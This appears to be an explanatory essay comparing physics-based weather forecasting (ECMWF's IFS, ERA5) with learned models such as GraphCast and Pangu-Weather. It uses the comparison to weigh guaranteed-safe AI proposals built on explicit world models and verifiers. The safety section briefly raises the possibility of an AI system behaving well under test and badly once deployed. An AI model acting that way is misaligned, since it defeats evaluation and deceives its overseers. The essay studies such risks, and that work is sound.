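# Learned weather models, physics-based forecasting and the case for explicit world models in AI safety

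## Explicit and learned world models, and why AI safety researchers care about the difference

Numerical weather prediction (NWP), the standard way of forecasting the weather, starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state and solves the equations that govern air, heat and water to compute the next state. Weather services have used it since the 1950s, and their forecasts have improved with faster computers, more observations and better models. Since 2022, learned weather models have been serious rivals to NWP. These are neural networks trained on past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere without being given the equations. The first ones came close to the physics-based forecasts, and later ones, including Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast, beat those forecasts on many standard scores.

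*GraphCast* (2022) reports that its network significantly outperformed the most accurate single forecasts that weather services were running on 90% of 1,380 targets, where a target is roughly one weather variable at one height and one lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). The network predicted hundreds of variables over ten days, for the whole globe, in under a minute. According to the paper, more computing power makes a physics-based forecast more accurate, but the physics-based system has no direct way to improve its underlying model from the archive of past weather, whereas a network learns only from that archive.

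This result matters outside meteorology because some AI safety researchers want to check AI systems against mathematical models of the world, ideally ones that people can read and audit. Weather forecasting already had such a model, developed over decades, and a network that learned from data has now competed with it publicly on the same scores.

### World models, readable and otherwise

A world model predicts what would happen after a given action or from a given state. A driver uses one when she judges that braking now will stop the car short of the crossing, even though she could not write the model down.

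An explicit world model is one that somebody has written down, as equations or rules that people can read and check part by part. The textbook formula for stopping distance is a small example:

d = v·t + v² / (2·μ·g)

Here v is the car's speed, t the driver's reaction time, μ the grip between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. The first term is the distance the car covers before the driver touches the brake, and the second is the distance covered while braking. At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of one second and a grip of 0.7, the car needs about 49 metres to stop. If rain cuts the grip to 0.4, it needs about 71 metres. A sceptical reader can challenge specific parts of the model by questioning the reaction time, looking up the grip of wet asphalt, or objecting that the formula ignores slopes.

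A black-box simulator is a trained network that predicts outcomes without containing parts a person can read as statements about the world. Suppose an engineer trains a network on a million recorded emergency stops to predict stopping distance from the car's speed and a dashboard-camera picture. It could easily be more accurate than the physics formula, because the recordings reflect the effects of worn tyres and loose gravel, which the formula leaves out. But no number inside the network represents the grip of the road, so someone who wants to know how wet asphalt affects its predictions has to run it on pictures of wet asphalt.

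The phrase "world model" has a second common use that is easy to confuse with this one. In much of AI research, it means a representation inside an AI system that helps the system interpret its surroundings and plan. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) uses it in that sense, as do people who argue over whether chatbots "have a world model". In the safety proposals discussed here, the world model is usually a separate object. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the main paper on those proposals, said in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that it is best to think of the world model as separate from the AI system, because people check the system against it.

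### Guaranteed-safe AI

The main paper is from 2024. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the name guaranteed-safe AI to a family of proposals that several researchers had been developing more or less independently. What the proposals share is the aim of giving an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee, and they all build the guarantee from the same components:

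- The **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it.
- The **safety specification** states mathematically which of those effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** produces or checks a proof, which others can audit, that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

Ben Goldhaber, another co-author, used power infrastructure as his example in the same interview. Filling in some details, imagine an AI system that runs part of an electricity grid. The world model covers how demand varies, how power flows through the lines and how generators respond to commands. The specification might require that the grid's frequency stay inside its permitted band. The verifier then has to establish something like this: for every starting condition c in some large set C,

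P_M(frequency leaves the band | π, c) ≤ p

where π is the AI system's way of choosing commands, M is the world model, and p is a small number (Goldhaber mentions one in a million). The subscript M carries a lot of weight. The probability is the one that the world model assigns, so the proof transfers to the actual grid only so far as the model is right about the actual grid.

Some properties can be proved about an AI system alone, without relying on a world model. For example, one can prove that a small change to an image never flips a classifier's answer, and the proof mentions only the classifier's inputs and outputs. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, accepts such proofs as useful but says that no physical kind of safety can be stated in those terms. On a power grid, the same command to open a particular circuit breaker is harmless on a mild afternoon and may black out a city on a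 cold evening when another line is already down. Whether the command does harm depends on what happens after it leaves the computer, so a claim about its safety needs a description of the grid it acts on.

*Safeguarded AI* is the founding document of a research programme at ARIA, a British government funding agency, and it sets out who should build what in more detail than the joint paper does. Under Dalrymple's plan for a "gatekeeper", advanced AI systems would help human experts write a scientific model of the relevant part of the world, then search for proofs about how a second AI system would behave in it. A simple, separately verified program would check the proofs. The candidates for a first demonstration were balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials and steering mobile-phone signals.

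The proposals are largely a reaction to how AI companies now test their systems. Testers ask a model a finite list of questions and count the unsafe answers. Unsafe answers reveal a problem, but in Dalrymple's view, finding none gives very little confidence about the questions nobody asked, and even less about elaborate software that users later build around the model. Ammann gave two further reasons why testing might mislead. An AI system might behave well under test and badly afterwards if it can tell the difference, and a sufficiently powerful system would change the world it operates in, so that conditions drift away from anything the testers tried. She compared the present state of AI with bridge-building in the 1870s, when, she said, apparently about a quarter of bridges fell down within ten years. Engineers can now use a model of a bridge to calculate the chance that it will collapse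 under a given load.

### How much can anyone read? A scale from 0 to 5

Not every world model in this scheme has to be as transparent as the stopping-distance formula. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if someone managed to build it.

- **Level 0:** There is no explicit world model, and whatever the AI system takes for granted about the world stays implicit in its training data and training method.
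- **Level 1:** A trained black-box simulator serves as the world model.
- **Level 2:** A trained network generates probabilistic causal models (models that say what causes what, and with what probability), and people test the network by checking that it gives enough credence to models scientists have already written.
- **Level 3:** The world model is itself a probabilistic causal model, or a weighted collection of them, and human experts have audited all of it, even if machine learning helped to draft it.
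- **Level 4:** The world model comes with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws, which means that it covers every behaviour the detailed physics can produce.
- **Level 5:** No particular world model limits the guarantee, because the safety specification has to hold in all possible worlds.

Level 0 fails the definition of guaranteed-safe AI, which requires a mathematical description of the system's effects. Level 1 is harder to classify, because a trained simulator is also a mathematical description, and a verifier can be asked to prove things relative to it. But such a proof concerns what the network predicts, and nobody can inspect the network to see whether its predictions are trustworthy. Dalrymple's own programme requires roughly Level 3. He writes that teams of humans must audit the world model, because every later proof rests on it, so it must be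 written in a language humans understand. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an agenda that came out of an international meeting of AI researchers, describes a similar range, from probabilistic causal models to sound abstractions of physical laws. It doesn't mention black-box simulators, and it acknowledges that the models it describes "remain challenging to construct".

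On this scale, GraphCast would be roughly Level 1 if someone used it as a world model. Physics-based systems come closest to Level 3, because people wrote them and generations of specialists have examined their parts. Nobody has proved that they cover everything the atmosphere can do, which Level 4 would require.

The scale ranks world models by the assurance they could give, so a model can rank above another that predicts better. Zou, who works on the safety of autonomous systems at the University of York, explains how this can happen. A network may predict collisions well because it has learned that they increase when visibility is poor. A safety engineer wants to know what happens to a particular vehicle when visibility worsens during the journey or its sensors become less reliable, and which assumptions the answer depends on. Accurate predictions alone do not answer these questions. Accuracy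 still matters a great deal, because proofs based on a readable model that predicts badly would not describe the real world.

### The bitter lesson

A well-known argument in AI seems to predict that learned models will beat explicit ones. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) claims that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have ended up beating methods built on human knowledge, and by a large margin. The lesson is bitter for the researchers who understood the subject, because their methods lost. Sutton argues that building in expert knowledge helps at first but later holds a system back, while search and learning keep improving as computation gets cheaper.

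Sutton's examples come from AI. The program that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. Computer vision researchers abandoned hand-designed features such as edges and cylinders. Sutton does not discuss weather, but GraphCast can easily be seen as another example, in which learning replaces the equations of the atmosphere as it replaced human knowledge of chess strategy in game-playing programs.

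Dalrymple, one of the people behind guaranteed-safe AI, quotes the essay with approval in his programme document. He takes from it that humans should build a general language for models and let AI systems do much of the writing under expert supervision, rather than try to write down a fixed catalogue of the kinds of things the world contains. His world models would therefore be partly products of machine learning, but they would still have to end up in a form that people can audit. The weather record appears to count against this requirement.

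### The inference

A version of the worry surfaced as soon as researchers began discussing the joint paper online. One commenter on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* thought it very likely that nobody could build a readable world model able to predict the world as well as the AI system it was meant to check, even with vast amounts of AI labour. The example was computer code. If an AI system writes software, the world model has to tell safe code from code with a hidden security hole. A more cautious model does not help, because one that cannot tell the two apart will either let the hole through or forbid all code. And telling them apart, the commenter argued, probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI system has. (A defender of the proposal replied that the model need only predict the variables its specification mentions.)

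That exchange had no track record to appeal to. Weather forecasting seems to supply one, and the argument from it goes as follows:

1. Weather forecasting had a mature explicit world model, based on known physical laws and improved over decades.
2. Learned models, which nobody had given those laws, overtook it.
3. So explicit world models will be uncompetitive with learned ones in other domains as well.
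4. So safety methods that rely on explicit world models will be uncompetitive too.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about meteorology that anyone can check against the forecasting record. Step 3 generalises from a single domain, on the reasoning that weather was a favourable case for explicit models. If equations lose to learned models where the physics is well understood, they should do worse in economies or hospitals, where nobody has equations nearly as good. Step 4 moves from forecasting to safety, so it depends on the assumption that a world model that predicts less accurately is also a worse basis for proofs.

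"Uncompetitive" can mean more than one thing in step 4. One of Dalrymple's goals for his programme is a controller with a verified safety bound that also outperforms controllers without one, at least in simulation. By that standard, a world model that substantially reduces the system's performance is a failure. But in his account of how the approach could change the course of AI development, it would be enough for safeguarded systems to deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI during the research, provided it takes less than fifteen years.

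## How a physics-based weather forecast is made

The argument from weather starts with the claim that forecasters had a mature explicit world model based on known physical laws. That is mostly right, but parts of the model are fitted to past observations. Following one forecast from start to finish is the easiest way to see which parts. Suppose that on Monday someone in Hamburg wants to know whether it will rain on Saturday.

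The forecast comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European states run jointly. Its physics-based system, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), is the usual benchmark for learned models.

Around 1900, Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed that meteorologists could use the laws of physics to calculate the future state of the atmosphere from measurements of its present state. According to *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015), there were few routine observations at the time and nobody knew whether the weather was predictable at all. Lewis Fry Richardson later tried the calculation with simplified equations and had little success. In 1950 a team in Princeton ran the first computer forecasts, for days that had already passed, and in 1954 a group in Stockholm made the first ones in real time.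 Solving the full set of equations became feasible only with the supercomputers of the 1970s.

### Observations

*From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day, of which about 60 million pass quality control and become available to the IFS. Most come from about 90 satellite instruments. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys supply the rest.

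Satellites measure radiation, from which forecasters have to infer the temperature and humidity of the atmosphere. Each gas absorbs and emits radiation at its own wavelengths, so the measurements contain information about conditions at different heights.

*The ERA5 global reanalysis* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020) describes two quality-control checks. A blacklist excludes data known to be poor, such as readings from stuck pressure sensors. The second check compares each observation with a recent short forecast and screens out those that differ by far more than the expected errors, so the physics-based model already influences which data the system will use.

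### Data assimilation

Sixty million observations are too few to determine the state of the atmosphere at hundreds of millions of grid points, and they leave wide gaps over oceans and deserts. Data assimilation fills these gaps by starting from a short forecast and correcting it with the new observations.

With one variable, the calculation fits on a few lines. Say the earlier forecast gives 10 °C for Hamburg, with an error variance of 4, and a thermometer reads 12 °C, with an error variance of 1. The best estimate x is the one that minimises this cost:

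J(x) = (x − 10)² / (2·4) + (x − 12)² / (2·1)

Each term penalises distance from one source of information, and the penalty is heavier for the more reliable source. The cost is lowest where its slope is zero:

(x − 10)/4 + (x − 12)/1 = 0, so x = 11.6

The estimate, which meteorologists call the analysis, is 11.6 °C. It lies four-fifths of the way from the forecast to the thermometer reading because the thermometer's variance is a quarter of the forecast's. The analysis has a variance of 1/(1/4 + 1/1) = 0.8, lower than that of either source, so combining a good thermometer reading with even a mediocre forecast gives a better estimate than the reading alone.

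The IFS does this for the whole globe with a method called 4D-Var (four-dimensional variational assimilation), which ECMWF introduced in 1997. Apart from a term that corrects for instrument biases and another with a minor effect, the cost function has the same shape:

J(x) = ½ (x − x_b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − x_b) + ½ (y − H(x))ᵀ R⁻¹ (y − H(x))

Now x is a very long list of every variable at every grid point at the start of a time window, usually 12 hours long. x_b holds the short forecast's values for the same moment, and y holds all the observations in the window. The matrices B and R replace the variances 4 and 1.

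B also describes how forecast errors in different places are correlated, so a reading in one place can correct the forecast in places without a thermometer. Suppose Bremen's thermometer has failed, the forecast for Bremen also has variance 4, and its errors have a covariance of 3 with Hamburg's. The reading in Hamburg was 2 °C above the forecast, so the assimilation raises the estimate of Bremen's temperature by 3/(4 + 1) × 2 = 1.2 °C. B also describes how errors in different variables are correlated, so a temperature reading can change the estimate of the wind.

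H(x) is what the instruments would have measured if x were the true state. To calculate it, the system runs the forecast model from the start of the window to the time of each observation, then simulates the measurement, including the radiation a satellite would detect. A satellite reading at 15:00 can correct the estimate for 09:00 because the model's equations connect the states at the two times. The analysis therefore depends on the forecast model as well as the observations.

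The system can't minimise such a function in one step, so it finds an approximate correction with a simplified, lower-resolution version of the model, reruns the full model from the corrected state, and repeats. The final analysis is the starting point for Saturday's forecast.

### The equations and the grid

The equations are budgets for momentum, mass, energy and water. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) gives them in coordinates that suit a rotating sphere. In simpler notation, and without small smoothing terms, they are:

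- **Momentum:** Dv/Dt = −(1/ρ)∇p − f k × v + P_v. Pressure differences push the air, and the Earth's rotation deflects it.
- **Mass:** ∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρv). Air that leaves one place has to arrive in another.
- **Energy:** DT/Dt = κTω/p + P_T. Air warms under compression and cools as it expands, and it also gains and loses heat in other ways, for example when water vapour condenses.
- **Water:** Dq/Dt = P_q. The humidity of a moving parcel of air changes only through processes such as evaporation, condensation and mixing.

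Here v is the wind, ρ the density of the air, p its pressure, T its temperature and q its humidity. D/Dt is the rate of change measured while moving with the air, ω is the rate at which the pressure on that air changes, f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation, k points upwards, and κ is a constant of the gas. The ideal gas law connects pressure, density and temperature. The equations account for each gain and loss of momentum and heat in a parcel of air. The P terms represent the effects of everything too small for the grid.

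The operational IFS also makes a simplifying assumption, stated in its documentation, that the pressure at each height exactly balances the weight of the air above it. This works well for large weather systems but less well inside a violent updraught.

No one can write down an exact solution to the equations, so the IFS divides the atmosphere into layers and grid points and calculates changes in discrete time steps. To calculate how air moves, it traces the air arriving at each grid point back to where it was one step earlier. For example, grid points might be 30 kilometres apart, with a west wind of 10 metres per second and a step of ten minutes. The air arriving at a grid point in Hamburg was then 6 kilometres to the west when the step began, a fifth of the way to the next point. If Hamburg was at 12 °C and the next point at 8 °C, straight-line interpolation gives a new temperature of 12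 − 0.2 × 4 = 11.2 °C. The IFS uses a more accurate interpolation method and then adds the effects of pressure, rotation and the P terms. In 2015, global forecasting systems did these calculations at about half a billion points per step.

At every step the IFS also converts the wind, temperature and surface pressure into a sum of waves around the globe, because some calculations take less computation in that form, and then converts them back. Humidity stays on the grid because the conversion can produce negative amounts of water.

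### Parameterisation

Rain in Hamburg may depend on showers only a kilometre or two across, small enough to fit between the grid points. The IFS represents them with a parameterisation, an approximate formula for the P terms. The parameterisation for rising, cloud-forming air is called the convection scheme. According to ECMWF's *Convective cloud processes and precipitation*, it predicts the effect of clouds on the surrounding air rather than the individual clouds. This effect consists of the heat that condensation releases, the rain, and the transport of moisture and momentum.

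The scheme treats the convective clouds around a grid point as a single rising plume. If M is the amount of air rising through a given height z, then

(1/M) · dM/dz = ε − δ

where ε is the rate at which the plume draws in surrounding air and δ the rate at which it loses air. A plume that draws in a lot of dry air stops rising sooner and rains less. The scheme also needs a rule for how much air enters at the bottom of the cloud, another for when droplets become rain, and a description of the downdraughts, all of which Bechtold and Jakob, in *Convection III*, include in a list for trainee forecasters and modellers.

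Physics alone does not give one correct value of ε for all the clouds around a grid point. Developers start from theory and detailed studies of clouds, then adjust the formula and its constants until forecasts agree better with measurements. ECMWF's *Atmospheric physics* describes parameterisation as combining statistical methods with simplified physical models. Upgrades to the IFS show how much the data matter. Between 2006 and 2016, ECMWF thoroughly revised how the model's plumes draw in air. According to Hersbach and colleagues, this and related changes made the distribution of rain rates match satellite measurements much better. Another revision, to the rule for the amount of rising air, moved the model's daily peak of rain over land from noon to late afternoon.

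Showers in the IFS tended to stay in one place when real ones drifted inland from the coast. The version that went live in May 2026 passes much of the convective rain to a different part of the model, where the wind can carry it. Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling (2025), in *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*, checked the new forecasts against rain radar and found improvements over Europe and the USA. The upgrade also made temperature forecasts near the ground in the tropics 1–2% worse, partly because of changes to the physics. Adjusting one formula often causes side effects elsewhere that modellers have to accept or repair.

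The IFS is therefore an explicit world model with fitted parts. Unlike the weights of a neural network, each fitted constant belongs to a formula somebody chose for a stated reason, so a specialist can ask whether a value of ε is plausible for real clouds. But the conservation laws alone would give poor forecasts of rain, and some of the system's accuracy comes from decades of adjustment to data.

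### Chaos and ensembles

A forecast made with perfect equations could still be wrong, because a tiny change in the starting conditions can lead to a very different outcome. Henri Poincaré recognised this early in the twentieth century, and Edward Lorenz founded chaos theory while trying to work out how predictable the atmosphere is.

A rough calculation shows why this limits lead time. If an error of 0.1 °C doubles every two days, it reaches 3.2 °C after ten days. Halving the initial error, which could take years of work on satellites and assimilation, delays this by only two days. Lead time is even more limited in the real atmosphere, because errors in small features grow fastest and then spread to larger ones. Bauer and colleagues put the limit at hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for accurate forecasts of high-impact weather, and about a month for large-scale weather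 patterns.

Forecast errors can travel long distances. A six-day forecast for 15 February 2014 had large errors over Europe, and researchers traced them to the tropical eastern Pacific, where there were few wind observations. When they reran the forecast and held that region close to the analysis, about half of the error over Europe disappeared.

Since nobody knows the exact starting state of the atmosphere, ECMWF runs an ensemble of one unperturbed "control" forecast and 50 others that each start from a slightly different state. If 35 of those 50 predict rain in Hamburg on Saturday, a first estimate of the probability is 70%. Weather services may refine this estimate by including neighbouring grid points or by correcting for the errors of past forecasts. They test the probabilities by checking whether it rains on about 70% of the occasions when the forecast probability was 70%.

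The perturbations have to be about as large as the real uncertainty and produce plausible weather. *Improving mesoscale aspects in the ensemble forecast initial conditions* (Leutbecher, Lock and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in how ECMWF built the starting states, which appeared after it refined the grid of its data assimilation ensemble from 18 to 9 kilometres. In tests on Tropical Cyclone Freddy, some forecasts started with a storm with two centres. The latest upgrade corrected this problem.

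ECMWF also varies the parameterisations at random from one forecast to the next, because the constants in them are uncertain. Polichtchouk and colleagues report that surface winds differed too much between forecasts, so ECMWF narrowed the range of the random changes.

Until May 2026, ECMWF also issued a separate high-resolution forecast called HRES, which many studies compared with learned models. In the previous version of the IFS, HRES was already identical to the ensemble's control forecast, so ECMWF removed the duplication. The former HRES data are now called "ENS control" (ECMWF, 2026).

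### Progress and cost

Meteorologists often track forecasting progress using the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5 kilometres up. They measure how well the predicted departures from normal correlate with the real ones. Bauer and colleagues report that, by this measure, forecasts for three to ten days ahead gained about one day of lead time per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020) gives the same rate over a longer period: one-week forecasts in 2020 were about as good as three-day forecasts in 1980.

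The governing equations were known throughout, and Bauer and colleagues attribute the largest gains in forecast accuracy to better parameterisations, ensembles and data assimilation. By 2015, forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere, which has fewer weather stations, were nearly as accurate as those for the Northern Hemisphere, mainly because variational assimilation made better use of satellite data.

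A finer grid also helps, but it takes much more computing. The IFS now runs at a spacing of about 9 kilometres. Halving the spacing means four times as many columns of air and roughly twice as many time steps, so about eight times as much arithmetic. By the same reasoning, a 1-kilometre grid would need about 700 times as much, even without adding layers. In the latest upgrade, ECMWF reduced computing requirements by about 40% by storing numbers with fewer digits in part of the assimilation and using a coarser grid for one step of the assimilation ensemble.

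### How ERA5 is made

ECMWF's old analyses are an inconsistent record of past weather because the system changed so often. A sudden warming in the archive might come from the atmosphere or from a new version of the IFS. A reanalysis avoids this problem by running one fixed version over decades of old observations. ERA5, the European reanalysis, uses a version from 2016. It gives hourly estimates from January 1940 onwards, on a 31-kilometre grid with 137 vertical levels.

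Its production repeats the steps above. A short forecast provides the first estimate for a 12-hour window, 4D-Var corrects it with that window's observations, and the resulting analysis starts the next short forecast. Ten lower-resolution versions run alongside to estimate the uncertainty. One day of computing typically completes only six to nine days of past weather, so ECMWF ran several periods in parallel and joined them afterwards. Hersbach and colleagues found few serious jumps at the joins. The worst is in temperature high in the atmosphere on 1 January 2000, where the team had switched to a different estimate of the forecast errors. ECMWF later released a corrected version for 2000–2006.

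ERA5 also provides a check on the rate of progress. Its predecessor, ERA-Interim, used a 2006 version of the IFS. When ECMWF forecast the same past weather with both systems, the newer one gained up to a day of lead time. ERA5 used some extra and reprocessed observations, but most of the gain presumably came from ten years of improvements to the system, especially better analyses.

ERA5 is partly model output, not just a set of measurements. Where observations are sparse, the physics of the IFS largely determines the values. The rainfall comes from short forecasts, so it depends on the convection scheme. Its monthly rainfall has a correlation of 77% with an independent record, up from 67% for ERA-Interim. ERA5 can also underestimate extremes. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues report in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* that when Storm Egon crossed the Channel in January 2017, instruments measured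 a gust of 40.6 metres per second, while the strongest in ERA5 was 32.7. The successor, ERA6, has a 14-kilometre grid and reached 38.7 for the same storm, but ECMWF doesn't expect to publish the first parts until towards the end of 2027. Most learned weather models currently train on ERA5.

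## How the learned weather models work

To forecast Saturday's weather in Hamburg, GraphCast starts on Monday with two analyses of the whole globe, one for the present and one for six hours earlier. From these it predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction and the present state as its next two inputs, and so on. It reaches Saturday after twenty steps, and a ten-day forecast takes forty. The IFS also works in steps, but they are much shorter, and it calculates each one from physical equations. GraphCast calculates each step with a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, come from training.

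### One step of GraphCast

GraphCast represents a weather state on a grid with a point every 0.25° of latitude and longitude, or about 28 kilometres at the equator. Each of the 1,038,240 points has five surface variables, such as air temperature and rainfall, and six more at each of 37 pressure levels, including wind, temperature and humidity. That makes 227 numbers per point and about 236 million in total. The network also receives the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, the time of day and year, the height of the ground, and whether each point is land or sea, none of which needs to be forecast.

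The first part of the network, the encoder, transfers all this to a mesh. The points of a latitude-longitude grid crowd together near the poles, so GraphCast's designers built the mesh from an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. They split each triangle into four, moved the new corners out to the surface of the sphere, and did this six times. The finished mesh has 40,962 nodes, spread almost evenly and roughly 110 kilometres apart. For each node, the encoder combines the data from nearby grid points into a list of 512 numbers with no assigned meanings.

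The second part, the processor, passes information between nodes in 16 rounds. In each round it computes a message along every connection in the mesh and then updates every node:

message from A to B = F(connection, A, B)

new B = B + G(B, sum of all messages arriving at B)

F and G are small neural networks. Each round has its own pair, which is the same everywhere on the globe. If there is a storm west of Hamburg, messages from the western nodes can carry that information to Hamburg's node, and G determines how that node's 512 numbers change.

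GraphCast keeps the connections from every earlier stage of the mesh, including the edges of the original icosahedron, which span about 7,000 kilometres. These long connections let information cross the globe within a single forecast step. With connections between neighbouring nodes only, it could travel about 1,800 kilometres in the step's 16 rounds of message passing.

The last part, the decoder, converts the lists of the three mesh nodes around each grid point into 227 numbers, which GraphCast adds to the present state at that point. If the temperature in Hamburg is 12 °C and the decoder produces −1.5, the forecast for six hours later is 10.5 °C.

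GraphCast uses the same small networks everywhere, so it needs only 36.7 million weights, few by the standards of modern AI. But a specialist who wants to question how it treats showers has no equivalent of ε, the parameter in the IFS that sets the rate at which rising air draws in the air around it. Whatever GraphCast has learned about showers is spread over the weights of F, G and the other networks.

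### Training GraphCast

The developers trained GraphCast on ERA5 states six hours apart from 1979 to 2017, about 57,000 of them. Training means adjusting the weights to reduce a loss, a single number that measures how bad the forecasts are. GraphCast's loss is a weighted squared error:

L = average of Σⱼ sⱼ · wⱼ · aᵢ · (x̂ᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ)²

Here x̂ᵢⱼ is the forecast of variable j at grid point i, and xᵢⱼ is ERA5's value. The average runs over grid points, forecast steps and starting dates. The other symbols are weights that people chose:

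- sⱼ puts the variables on a common scale by dividing by the variance of their usual six-hour changes. If a temperature typically changes by 2 °C in six hours, an error of 1 °C counts as 1²/2² = 0.25. If a wind component typically changes by 4 metres per second, an error of 2 counts the same.
- wⱼ makes some variables matter more than others. Above the surface it is proportional to pressure, as a stand-in for the density of the air, so an error at 1,000 hectopascals counts twenty times as much as one at 50. At the surface, temperature has a weight of 1 and the other four variables have 0.1 each.
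- aᵢ is the area around the grid point. Without it, the crowded points near the poles would count too much.

These choices affect where the model does well. *GraphCast* reports that the levels at 50 hectopascals and higher up together carry only 0.66% of the total weight, and that the targets on which HRES still did better were disproportionately in the stratosphere.

In each training update, the software makes forecasts from 32 starting dates, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. In the first 300,000 updates, each forecast covered a single six-hour step, and each state in the archive served as a starting point about 170 times on average.

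In single-step training, GraphCast's inputs were all ERA5 states, but in a real forecast every input after the first step is at least partly its own imperfect output. This is a small case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model trains and those in which people use it. To reduce it, the developers ran another 11,000 updates in which GraphCast forecast several steps in a row from its own output, starting with two and increasing to twelve, or three days. The loss covered all the steps, so training also adjusted the weights to reduce the effect of early errors on later steps. The whole training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips.

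### Pangu-Weather

Huawei's Pangu-Weather uses the same horizontal grid with 13 pressure levels. Bi, Xie and colleagues explain in *Pangu-Weather* (2022) that earlier learned models often treated the atmosphere as a set of flat maps, although processes such as convection and radiation connect different heights. Pangu-Weather divides the atmosphere into about half a million blocks, most two pressure levels deep and four grid points across in each horizontal direction.

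The network is a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. It uses a calculation known as attention to determine how much each block should influence the others nearby:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√D + B) V

Q, K and V are lists of numbers that the network computes from the blocks' contents, and D is the length of each list. QKᵀ measures how relevant one block's contents are to another's, softmax turns the results into shares that add up to 1, and V holds the information to pass on. Pangu-Weather does this within windows of up to 144 neighbouring blocks to reduce computation, and shifts the windows from one layer to the next so that information can cross their borders.

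In an ordinary image transformer, B depends only on where two patches lie relative to each other. That suits photographs, since a cat looks much the same anywhere in the frame. On a map of the Earth, however, 0.25° of longitude spans 28 kilometres at the equator and 14 at 60° north, and typical winds and temperatures vary with latitude and height. Pangu-Weather therefore learns separate values of B for different latitudes and heights, though not for different longitudes. This gives the first layer about 527 times as many position parameters as usual, but Bi and colleagues report that the network still trained faster.

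Pangu-Weather also deals with accumulating errors differently from GraphCast. Its developers trained four separate networks to forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead, and the system combines them to use as few runs as possible. A seven-day forecast takes seven runs of the 24-hour network instead of 168 runs of the one-hour network. In a test on March 2018, errors grew much more slowly with the 24-hour network. Training is also simpler because no network has to train on its own output. A drawback is that forecasts for neighbouring hours can come from different sequences of networks. Hour 24 takes one run, while hour 23 takes six (6 + 6 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 1), and nothing in the training makes the two forecasts consistent.

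The four networks have about 256 million parameters in total. Training each one took 15 or 16 days on 192 Nvidia V100 processors, and accuracy was still improving when the computing budget ran out.

### Why the forecasts blur

Suppose a storm will bring a gust of 40 metres per second to one of two towns, each equally likely, and the other town will stay calm. A forecast of 40 for the first town and 0 for the second is exactly right half the time and wrong by 40 in both towns the other half, so its mean squared error is either 0 or 1,600 and averages 800. A forecast of 20 for both towns is always wrong by 20, so its mean squared error is always 400. Training on squared error therefore pushes a network towards forecasting 20 for both towns, an outcome that can never happen. A crane operator who stops work at 30 metres per second and relied on that forecast would keep working in either town,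 although one of them is certain to get 40.

Meteorologists call this the double penalty: a storm in the wrong place counts as an error where the forecast put it and again where it actually was. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive the general rule. Take a quantity whose real variations around its mean have a standard deviation of 1. If the forecast's variations have standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ with the real ones, the expected squared error is

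σ² + 1 − 2σρ

The squared error is lowest when σ = ρ. With a correlation of ρ = 0.6, a forecast with realistic variations (σ = 1) has an error of 0.8, and one that shrinks them to 60% of their real size (σ = 0.6) has an error of 0.64. Small features are harder to predict than large ones, and both get harder to predict with lead time, so the forecast that minimises the squared error loses fine detail first and gets smoother as lead time increases.

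Subich and colleagues saw this happen while training a coarser version of GraphCast. The network first smoothed away temperature patterns with a wavelength of about 400 kilometres, then gradually restored them as it got better at predicting them. The researchers estimate that the standard GraphCast has an effective resolution of 1,250 kilometres, despite its 28-kilometre grid. Multi-step training makes the blurring worse, because the loss then includes forecasts up to three days ahead.

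Blurring a forecast reduces its squared error, so it could make a learned model look better than it is when compared with a physics-based model that produces sharp forecasts. GraphCast's developers tested this by blurring its forecasts and those of HRES, each by the amount that minimized its error. GraphCast still did better on 88% of the targets, compared with 90% without the added blurring, so blurring explains few of its wins.

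Pangu-Weather minimises the absolute error instead of the squared error, according to *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023). With two towns, committing and averaging give the same absolute error, but with three, the lowest error comes from forecasting no storm. If the gust is equally likely to hit each town, forecasting it for one of them gives a mean absolute error of 17.8 on average, while forecasting calm air everywhere gives 13.3.

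### GenCast

A more useful answer for the two towns would be several forecasts, about half with the gust in one town and half with it in the other. GenCast, a later model from Google DeepMind, produces such forecasts by diffusion, a technique common in image generators. Each 12-hour step begins with random noise covering the globe (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023, *GenCast*). A network that is also given the two latest weather states refines the noise repeatedly until it becomes a plausible change in the weather. GenCast then adds this change to the current state. Repeating the process with different noise produces different forecasts, which together form an ensemble.

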